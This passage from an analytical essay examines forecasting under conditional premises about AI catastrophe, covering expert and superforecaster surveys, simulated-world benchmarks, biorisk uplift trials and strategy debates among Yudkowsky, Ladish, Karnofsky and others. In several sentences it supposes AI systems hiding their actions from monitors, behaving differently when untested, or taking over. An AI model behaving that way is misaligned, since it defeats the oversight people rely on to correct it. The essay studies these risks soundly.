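McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used part of this check in a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. Their main question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) for about an hour each. They asked each person which earlier events, each at least 10% likely, would most change their estimate of this risk. They then turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions.

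Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, and the team used a first round of ratings to choose questions for a longer survey. In that survey, the same eight spent about 20 minutes on each question, and 11 experts worried about AI answered some of the questions. Both groups estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. On average, the superforecasters put the overall risk at 0.25% and the experts put it at about 17%.

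The survey software asked people to reconsider if

P(H) × P(E given H)

was higher than their P(E). McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often made this mistake at first, which is the same conjunction fallacy that Tversky and Kahneman found in Istanbul. But the prompt tested only the lower bound on the overall risk. Someone who gave P(H) as 90%, P(E given H) as 10% and P(E) as 50% would pass, although these numbers fit together only if P(E given not-H) is an impossible 410%. The survey didn't ask for P(E given not-H), so it couldn't catch such mistakes. Nor could it show whether people whose answers were consistent would accept the value that their answers implied.

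Estimates that are consistent may still need revision. For example, one superforecaster gave a 0.5% probability that by 2030 AI systems would shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or other basic parts of life, and said that this would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. These answers are consistent because 0.5% times 10% is 0.05%, which is less than the total risk of 0.1%. They also imply that half of the total risk lies in futures where the event happens by 2030, and that the risk is about 0.05% if it doesn't. A forecaster who didn't intend either implication should revise the numbers, though no rule of probability requires it.

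A group's average estimates can also contradict each other even when each member's estimates are consistent. The eight superforecasters gave the same event an average probability of 16%, and said on average that it would multiply the risk of extinction by 13. Applied to their average risk of 0.25%, this puts extinction at more than 3% if the event happens. Futures with the event would then contribute about 0.5% to the overall risk, which is twice the average the group gave for that overall risk. The contradiction comes from combining averages, because the person who multiplied the risk by 100 was also the one who thought the event very unlikely. Anyone who multiplies a group's average P(H) by its average P(E given H) from a published table can make the same mistake.

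A smaller follow-up survey came closer to the full check. Seven of the superforecasters considered the 16 possible combinations of four events happening or not happening. They gave each combination a probability, with the 16 adding up to 100%, and estimated the risk of extinction in each. A spreadsheet then showed them the overall risk their answers implied.

The average overall risk was now 0.94%, almost four times as high as before. Two people had roughly quadrupled their estimates, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%, while five hadn't changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the exercise or events in the months between the surveys changed the two people's minds. They also averaged the probabilities of the combinations separately from the risks, which may have affected the total.

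Thinking through the combinations might therefore have shown two people that they had overlooked some of the risk. It could also have made the risk seem higher because they spent time imagining it, as happened to the baseball fans who explained an Expos victory. The fuller check can't distinguish these possibilities, because the answers add up in both cases.

The check also can't settle the disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts, because overall risks of 0.25% and 17% can each be part of a consistent set of opinions. The study had the more modest aim of finding questions whose answers would change people's minds. By the superforecasters' ratings, its questions about events up to 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting websites. These ratings measure how much people expect to learn from the answers, which may differ from how much they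 should learn.

Some of the premises will soon come true or fail. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants again after 2030 to see whether they change their estimates as much as they said they would. If they don't, either they misjudged their own reactions or they learned something else in the meantime. The question about extinction will take longer to resolve. *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public version of the main questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, has an end date of July 1, 2100.

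### Replaying simulated worlds

A computer can run a simulated world thousands of times, which is impossible with the real one. In 2017, the American intelligence research agency IARPA proposed rerunning games of *Civilization*, in which players build rival empires, to test forecasts of what would have happened. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI models, which people increasingly use to make forecasts.

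Lee and colleagues run a simulated world up to a certain point, write a report on its state and ask a model what will happen next. They then replay the world from that point, usually 1,000 times, with different random events. If a city burns down in 30 of 1,000 replays, the probability of that event is about 3%. They can therefore compare a forecast with a probability instead of with a single result. They can also check a conditional forecast by counting only the replays in which its premise is true, provided there are enough of them.

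Lee and colleagues tested 24 models on premises of this kind using eight games of FreeCiv, a free version of *Civilization*. Each game had five computer-run empires. A model read a report on the first 60 turns and estimated the probability of a later event, such as one empire having more territory than another. The researchers then revealed a fact about turns 61 to 90, for example that an empire had lost three cities or that two empires had gone to war, and asked the same question again. They did this for 400 question-fact pairs, using only facts that were true in at least 100 replays.

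Where the fact should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points, the models adjusted their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. Across all 400 pairs, the new forecasts were on average no better than the old ones, and only seven of the 24 models improved overall. The size of the error varied with the kind of question. The models had no general tendency to adjust too much or too little, unlike the people in Aina and colleagues' experiment, who usually adjusted too little.

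The models did worst on questions where the fact seemed easiest to use. For example, they learned that an empire had lost three cities and had to predict how many it would have later. Updating increased their average squared error by 0.053 on these questions and reduced it by 0.006 on all the others.

Even after learning the fact, the models had an average squared error of 0.119, equivalent to being off by about 34 percentage points. Using the rate of similar events in the other games as the forecast gave 0.064, or about 25 points. A forecaster who knew the true probability before the fact came out, and then ignored the fact, would have scored 0.015, or about 12 points. So most of the models' error came from misunderstanding how the game would develop, rather than from mishandling the new fact. Likewise, an analyst who handles a premise about AI well could still give a conditional estimate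 that is far off, because of a mistaken picture of AI development in general.

Lee and colleagues tested interventions in a different simulator, this one of an epidemic among 5,000 people. On day 21, a quarter, half or 90% of the population received a vaccine that made each exposure 95% less likely to cause an infection. The models predicted how many people would catch the disease by day 40 or day 60. Lee and colleagues could replay the same epidemic with and without vaccination, so they could measure the vaccine's effect without the confounding in the pause example.

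All 23 models whose answers could be fully compared did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better than less capable ones. Errors were largest when only a quarter of the population received the vaccine, partly because the models predicted the epidemic itself poorly. Without vaccination, only seven of the 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used just the information in the report. The results don't show that models handle interventions better than revealed facts, because the two tests used different worlds, questions and measures of error.

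The result most relevant to catastrophe is that models overestimated the probability of rare events. In a city simulator based on *SimCity*, Lee and colleagues selected events with a probability of 5% or less, such as unusual disasters. The true average was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. In FreeCiv, the true average for rare events was about 2%, and the models forecast 13% to 34%. More capable models exaggerated less in the city simulator, and the degree of exaggeration depended on how the researchers asked the questions. This is a reason to be suspicious when a model gives a disaster a probability of a few per cent, though it doesn't show that people exaggerate to the same degree.

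Simulations are useful only if forecasters make the same mistakes in them as elsewhere, and there is some evidence that they do. In FreeCiv, the models gave values that they thought outcomes had only a 25% chance of exceeding. Over the longest period tested, outcomes exceeded those values 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues then asked models to predict American measles cases between 1928 and the early 1960s. At 20 weeks ahead, the true number exceeded the equivalent forecast 82% of the time.

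Other features of the tests may make the models look worse than they are. A replay starts from the simulator's full memory, while the model sees only a report, so even a perfect forecaster might not reach the true probability. Lee and colleagues also ran most of the models with as little reasoning as the models' settings allowed.

The larger limit is that somebody has to program the simulated world. A simulator can give the exact probability that a vaccine will stop an epidemic because its programmers specified how the disease spreads. For loss of control, they would have to specify how advanced AI systems behave when nobody is testing them, which is the question in dispute. Replaying worlds can identify forecasters who handle premises badly and perhaps help train better ones, but it can't show whether the invented analyst's 40% should be 4%.

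### A premise that came true early

Sometimes a premise that people doubted turns out to be true, and their estimate is no longer hypothetical. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about epidemics that people cause, whether by accident or on purpose. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance of such an epidemic, with more than 100,000 deaths, in 2028. The experts then gave estimates that assumed AI language models had reached various levels of ability. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that a model could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

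In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants didn't expect a model to match the top team on the test until after 2030. But when the researchers gave the test to OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, it already matched the top team. According to the paper, models had probably also reached a second of the listed abilities.

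The discovery was a direct check on P(H), the probability of the premise, and the experts had set it too low. Their question supposed that a model would achieve the result in an evaluation in early 2026. The overall risk can't be lower than the probability of the premise multiplied by the risk if the premise is true. Anyone who gave both median estimates, 0.3% for the overall risk and 1.5% for the risk if the premise is true, could therefore give the premise a probability of at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%. Someone with those estimates who then learned only that the premise was true should have raised their estimate of the overall risk to 1.5%.

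A later survey suggests that forecasters as a group didn't settle on that number. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports answers from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, collected after o3 had matched the top team. The respondents' median probability for a large outbreak caused by people in 2028 was again 0.3%. The new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage with fewer deaths, which should, if anything, have raised the answer slightly. But this was a different panel with many more superforecasters, so the comparison can't show that any particular person failed to update.

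If the two panels did think alike, the 1.5% was probably too high. Experts who imagined a model as good as top virologists on a written test may have assumed it could also guide a beginner through real laboratory work. They may also have imagined the world of the 2030s, when they expected such a model to exist. The premise came true, but these assumptions did not necessarily come true with it. Other estimates conditional on a test result also depend heavily on what else people assume the result would show.

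A laboratory trial soon tested the assumption about novices. A researcher who worked on the trial wrote for METR (2026) that o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, but that it was still unclear whether AI could help a novice do laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in making a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and several AI models from mid-2025, some without their usual biological safeguards, while the rest could use only the internet.

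Parry and colleagues had asked their panel to predict how many people would complete all three of the most important tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of the whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The small difference between the two groups of novices could easily be due to chance. Most of the panel had expected AI to help much more than it did, and the forecasts from the virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest from the result. There were only 17 virologists, so their ranking last may not mean much.

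Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. A fall makes sense because AI had helped novices less than the forecasters expected, but whether a third was the right amount is harder to judge. The trial measured what novices can do in eight weeks, but an outbreak could also be caused by skilled people using AI, or by a laboratory accident that might not involve AI.

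The panel also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it, the median risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters didn't expect this. After seeing the first results, they predicted that only 7% of people with AI would succeed in a 2026 trial, rising to 11% in 2030. But the earlier experts had been just as doubtful about the virology test, and AI models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

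Researchers have a good way to turn a doubtful premise into something testable. They ask people to estimate the risk given each possible result of an experiment, run the experiment, and see whether people then change their estimates as they said they would. Someone studying loss of control could do the same with a trial of whether monitors catch AI systems that try to hide what they are doing. The method checks whether people can predict their own reactions and gives them better evidence about one step towards the outcome, but it doesn't check the probability of the outcome.

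Even waiting until the end of 2028 will hardly show whether 0.3% or 1.5% was the right estimate of that year's epidemic risk. Suppose someone thinks the two are equally likely to be right. If no epidemic happens, the probability that 0.3% was right rises only from 50% to 50.3%, because both estimates made a year without an epidemic almost certain. If an epidemic does happen, the probability that 1.5% was right rises to 83%, but at least 100,000 people will have died.

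## Should one plan as if an unlikely premise were true?

It can make sense to plan as if an unlikely premise were true, but only if the plan would do enough good when the premise holds to justify it despite the low odds. Estimating a risk under a premise that turns out to be false does little harm, but a plan takes money and years of work whether or not its premise comes true, and it may also do damage. So the invented analyst can estimate a 40% chance that humans lose control if all leading developers drop safety testing, and still have no reason to spend a career preparing for that scenario.

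### Effort where it matters

People who act on an unlikely premise H often argue that their effort can make a difference only if H is true. If nothing they do matters when H is false, they lose nothing by ignoring that possibility, however probable it is.

The reasoning is valid when effort is useless in the other cases. Suppose a funder is choosing between two projects that would have the same results if some developer keeps testing. The funder then needs to compare them only in the futures where all the developers stop. In the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, cases where two options lead to the same results shouldn't affect the choice between them. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, call this his separability postulate and prove that it is equivalent to a dominance condition. Roughly, an option that is better supposing H, and just as good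 supposing not-H, is better overall.

The funder doesn't even need to know P(H) to compare these two projects, but does need it once there is a rival that works in the other futures. The expected reduction in risk from any plan is

P(H) × (reduction if H) + P(not-H) × (reduction if not-H).

Suppose Plan A cuts the risk by 10 percentage points if the developers all drop testing and does nothing otherwise. Plan B cuts it by 2 points if at least one developer keeps testing and does nothing otherwise. With P(H) at 10%, the plans are worth:

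- Plan A: 0.10 × 10 = 1 point
- Plan B: 0.90 × 2 = 1.8 points

Plan B is better, although its effect is only a fifth as large as Plan A's. Plan A would be better only if it cut the risk by more than 18 points when the developers drop testing, or if P(H) were above one in six.

In the running example, the risk is 2% if some developer keeps testing, and Plan B removes all of it, so no plan for those futures could do better. If all developers stop, there is much more risk to remove, and a perfect plan would remove 40 percentage points in that case, or 4 overall. An unlikely premise can therefore deserve attention because most of the danger lies in the futures where it holds. But Plan A would have to remove almost half of that danger to beat Plan B, and the risk may be high in those futures because it is hard to reduce.

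The argument for Plan A also holds if there is some doubt about whether effort is useless when H is false. If Plan B has only a 50% chance of working at all, its value falls to 0.9 points and Plan A is better.

*Different senses of alignment by default* applies similar reasoning to the whole problem of alignment. The essay sets out five views, ranging from the view that advanced AI is bound to have acceptable goals to the view that only halting its development would prevent catastrophe. Its author recommends concentrating on "affectable worlds", where people's choices make the most difference, and thinks the most affectable are those where alignment is "tractable", meaning that special effort is both necessary and likely to succeed. The author gives the view that alignment is tractable a probability of a little under 50%, but argues that it may still dominate the decision.

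Effort matters, nearly by definition, in a world where it is necessary and likely to succeed, but that doesn't help anyone choose which effort to make. The essay's formula also multiplies the probability of one world by the value and tractability of an intervention there, which leaves out the intervention's effects in other worlds. The writer does worry that interventions designed for intractable alignment could backfire if alignment is tractable. A full calculation would include that harm by adding up an intervention's effects in every world.

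### Yudkowsky's warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked this way of planning in April 2022, when he thought humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI was close to zero. He imagined someone with a clever scheme who reasons that everyone will die if it can't work, so they should act as if it will work. Yudkowsky answered that people who condition on a false fact have "mentally stepped out of reality". He supported this with arguments about probability and human habits.

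His main argument about probability is that most worlds where humanity survives don't contain the particular piece of luck the schemer is counting on. He expects the survivors to be people who accepted how bad things were, kept preparing, and were ready when something unexpected went right.

Suppose, for illustration, that humanity survives in 50 of 1,000 imagined futures. The scheme's assumption holds in 10 futures, and humanity survives in 8 of those. Survival is then 80% likely if the assumption holds, but the assumption holds in only 16% of the surviving futures. In the other 42, humanity survives through other kinds of luck, and someone who had prepared only for the scheme would be little help. Nobody has data on what surviving worlds look like, so Yudkowsky could be wrong about them. But someone who defends the scheme by saying that effort matters only if the assumption holds has to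 explain why nobody could make survival without the assumption more likely.

Yudkowsky also says that people don't stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet an unwelcome fact, they assume it away because they would be doomed if it were true. If someone makes five independent assumptions with a 30% chance each, the probability that all five hold is

0.3^5 = 0.00243, or 0.24%.

A plan that works only if one 30% assumption holds must cut the risk by 3.3 points when that assumption holds to match, on average, a plan that cuts the risk by 1 point whatever happens. A plan that needs all five assumptions would have to cut the risk by 411 points, which is impossible.

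Multiplying the probabilities of assumptions follows from probability theory, but the claim that people keep adding assumptions without counting them is about habits. Yudkowsky's rule that anyone would get to make such a bet only once is also about habits, since probability theory sets no such limit. Two independent assumptions with a 90% chance each have an 81% chance of both being true, which is much better than a single assumption with a 10% chance. Five assumptions also lower the overall probability less if the truth of one makes the others more likely. The rule is still useful to people who would otherwise lose count of their assumptions.

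He also thinks people overrate their plans in unfamiliar fields where many things can go wrong. He would give perhaps a 50% chance to a plan that seemed certain to work in theory, and he says a plan that seems 40% likely to work has no chance. The second figure is surely an exaggeration, but Plan A's 10 points would also be an estimate, probably by someone who likes the plan. If the true effect is half as large, Plan A is worth only half a point.

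Finally, Yudkowsky says that desperate schemes usually do harm, partly by taking resources from sounder work. Suppose that Plan A raises the risk by 1 point if some developer keeps testing. Its value is now

0.10 × 10 − 0.90 × 1 = 0.1 points.

Any harm above about 1.1 points would make Plan A worse than doing nothing. How much harm a scheme does is a question of fact, but Yudkowsky thinks people who invent such schemes are especially likely to overlook the harm, because they dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed anyway.

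A small, informal exercise supports his claims about habits. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (2024), by the blogger Raemon, describes asking three junior alignment researchers to plan a complete solution to a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* before making any move. Each researcher decided that the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, then gave that assumption about a 70% chance. When it proved false, they did the same with another. All nine assumptions were false. If they had been independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, this would happen only about once in 50,000 attempts.

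Someone had designed the level to have a solution, so when every other approach seemed to fail, the researchers had some reason to believe the assumption behind the last one. Their mistake was to think they had considered every approach. The same inference is weaker for alignment, because nobody has guaranteed that it has a solution. But puzzle designers set out to mislead players, and three people are a very small sample. A later group that included more experienced researchers did better. One found the right plan at the first attempt, and another chose a plan that failed but had given it a suitably low chance of working.

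### Ladish's reply

Yudkowsky's alternative was "dying with dignity", by which he meant that people who can't expect humanity to survive should still try to improve its chances slightly, and take pride in that. Jeffrey Ladish, who later led the AI safety group Palisade Research, found this depressing. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he proposed an attitude from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A losing player works out which cards, known as "outs", could still win the game, and plays so as to win if one turns up. Ladish thought this strategy was "identical" to Yudkowsky's, and that only the mindset differed.

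Ladish tells readers not to count on one clever scheme. He distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that must go right for humanity to survive. Suppose survival requires three independent achievements, each with a 20% chance, for an overall chance of 0.8%. Someone who raises one of these to 40% doubles the overall chance to 1.6%. The work helps only if the other two also succeed, which is 4% likely, but the person doesn't have to believe that they will. This is the soundest form of the argument for acting on an unlikely premise, because the effort is useless if the premise is false.

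However, it is hard to know whether an achievement is necessary. Joe Carlsmith doubted that survival required everything on Nate Soares's list, and readers raised a similar problem with Ladish's card game, since a player can know which cards are left in the deck but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. One reader pointed out that a drastic plan can look rational to someone who assumes, perhaps without noticing, that there is no other way. The same reader thought it much easier to do great damage than to solve the problem, so a few reckless people could outweigh many careful ones. Ladish accepted the concern but replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, giving the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. The cult still killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, so the example isn't very reassuring.

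Another reader objected that a card player has nothing to lose by playing for the best remaining out, however unlikely. Outside a game, an expensive or painful measure might be worthwhile if it improved humanity's chances by 2 percentage points, but not if it improved them by only 0.02 points.

Yudkowsky measures dignity in the logarithm of the odds of survival, so doubling the odds always earns one point. Going from odds of 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 earns as much as going from even odds to two to one, although the first adds only 0.1 percentage points to the probability of survival and the second adds about 17. This does no harm when applied to humanity's overall odds, because the plan that raises those the most also raises the probability the most. But averaging dignity points across possible worlds is misleading. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the odds are 1 in 1,000 and a 10% chance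 that they are even. A plan that doubles the odds only in the first case earns nine times as many points on average as a plan that doubles them only in the second, but it adds 0.09 percentage points to the chance of survival, compared with 1.7 for the other plan.

Yudkowsky and Ladish disagree mostly about how people respond to bleak odds. Ladish accepts those odds for the sake of argument, and both reject betting everything on a favourite scheme. Yudkowsky worries that hopeful people will deceive themselves, while Ladish worries that discouraged people will stop looking for plans. Ladish mentions a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing that every plan would fail. Both worries are plausible, and the best slogan probably depends on the audience.

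### Nearcasting

Holden Karnofsky had a more practical reason for working from an unlikely premise. As a funder, he found that many actions would help under one theory of how AI will develop and do harm under another. In 2022 he proposed "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. He named it after nowcasting, in which analysts estimate who would win an election if people voted today.

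Karnofsky's main example uses Magma, the fictional company from Ajeya Cotra's argument about AI takeover. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. They can delay its release by 6 to 24 months to make it safer, and no competitor will release something similar in that time. The rest of the world has changed little. Karnofsky acknowledged that this scenario implies a more sudden transformation than he expected.

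He thought the premise was useful anyway because it gives analysts something concrete to start from, and they can then ask how the real future might differ. He also argued that an early arrival would leave the least time to react, which makes preparation especially valuable. If analysts repeat the exercise as the world changes, they can see which conclusions still hold.

Karnofsky's main reservation was that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. He thought the evidence for this was weak, but expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later. The comparison with nowcasting is also too generous, because pollsters can soon check their methods against election results, while nearcasters have no similar check.

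The premise also covers much more than an early date. It includes the hopeful assumption that Magma is free to delay, and advice that depends on this could be useless to a company whose rivals are a few weeks behind. Yudkowsky's point about accumulating assumptions applies here, although Karnofsky lists his assumptions, so readers can count them.

In a later nearcast, *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky disagreed directly with Yudkowsky. Even supposing that the field working on AI takeover hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries, he gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover. AI systems at roughly human level might be easy to align, and could then outnumber misaligned ones and help contain them.

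Karnofsky contrasts this with the view that only a miracle can save humanity, so nothing matters except buying time and finding brilliant people. He thinks humanity could be doomed even if its efforts go well, or fine even if they go badly, and that "every little bit" of research, security and regulation helps. If he is right, effort matters in many worlds, and there is much less reason to plan for only one. He also suspects that the miracle view, though pessimistic, appeals to people who would rather do research than deal with publicity and regulators.

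That nearcast is now out of date in one respect. Karnofsky was reassured that the best models of the time had received very little reinforcement learning, though he guessed this would change. AI companies have since come to rely on it much more. Repeating the exercise, as he recommended, would show how much of his optimism depended on reinforcement learning playing such a small role.

A nearcaster in late 2026 has to start from the present rather than from 2022, so the premise becomes roughly that transformative AI will arrive within the next two or three years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord collects several relevant forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, gave a 28% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Ord gives transformative AI about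 a 10% chance of arriving within three years and a 20% chance within five, with a median date of 2038.

Ord expects the world of 2028 to have mostly the same leaders, companies and technologies as today. By 2035, he thinks, other companies may lead, China may have its own advanced chip industry, and unemployment may be above 10%. The premise therefore mainly requires an early arrival, and these forecasts suggest a probability of very roughly 10% to 30%. They came before METR's November findings on the long tasks that public models can now complete, so the lower end of that range now looks too low. But rapid progress in AI could also change politics and the economy sooner, making the rest of the premise less likely.

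### Spreading effort across timelines

An early arrival might deserve extra attention even if it is unlikely, because fewer people are prepared for it and the danger of a takeover is greater. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill question how far this goes in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They consider three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each, they estimate how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover, since preventing a takeover achieves less if the future then goes badly for some other reason. On their scale, 1 is close to the best possible future:

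| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The 2027 figures are lower than those for 2035 largely because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The 2045 figures are lower because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then. If 2027 and 2035 were equally likely, someone trying to prevent a takeover should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by at least 29% more than they could for 2035 on Taylor's figures, or 54% more on MacAskill's.

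Taylor and MacAskill describe this as a test of whether to "condition on" 2027, by which they mean planning for 2027 rather than believing in it. They note that the relative probabilities also matter. To pass the test, someone who thinks 2035 is three times as likely as 2027 would need to achieve about 3.9 times as much risk reduction for 2027 as for 2035 on Taylor's figures, or 4.6 times as much on MacAskill's.

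Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well meet the test when the dates are equally likely. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars usefully in a short time. Resources would also have longer to grow. The effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour 2045, since humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare. They admit they might have ranked the dates differently had they made their estimates on another day.

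Ord recommends planning for the whole range of dates. He compares a minister who picks the most convenient date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Planning only for the most likely period would also be a mistake. On Kokotajlo's forecast, that period is the next presidential term, but the AI he describes has a 65% chance of arriving before or after it.

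Ord distinguishes hedging against the early arrival of transformative AI, which means giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone justifies, from betting on it. He thinks governments hedge too little, while people who already work on AI risk may have started to bet. They may be neglecting projects that take years to pay off, such as founding a research field or training students. He once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book needs about five years to have an effect. But if transformative AI has only a one in five chance of arriving before then, the book keeps 80% of its expected value and is still better than any quicker project worth less than that.

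The book's advantage could disappear if quick work is especially valuable now, when few people are doing it. Ord accepts that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after they account for both.

The first grants in a field often achieve more than later ones, and these diminishing returns are a reason to divide money between plans. If every dollar did as much good as the last, a funder choosing between Plan A and Plan B should give everything to Plan B. Suppose instead that each doubling of a plan's budget adds the same benefit, and that a doubling is worth 1.8 times as much for Plan B as for Plan A. The funder should then give Plan A about 36% of the money, since 1/(1 + 1.8) ≈ 0.36, even though Plan A's premise has only a 10% chance of being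 true.

Individuals can't divide their time as easily, but they can specialise. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that people at leading AI companies and in important government jobs should concentrate more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities. An employee can then spend all their working time preparing for transformative AI in 2027 without expecting it to arrive then. This works only if enough other people are preparing for later dates. Delaney suggests studying how the field currently divides its effort, which would help people see which timelines it is neglecting.
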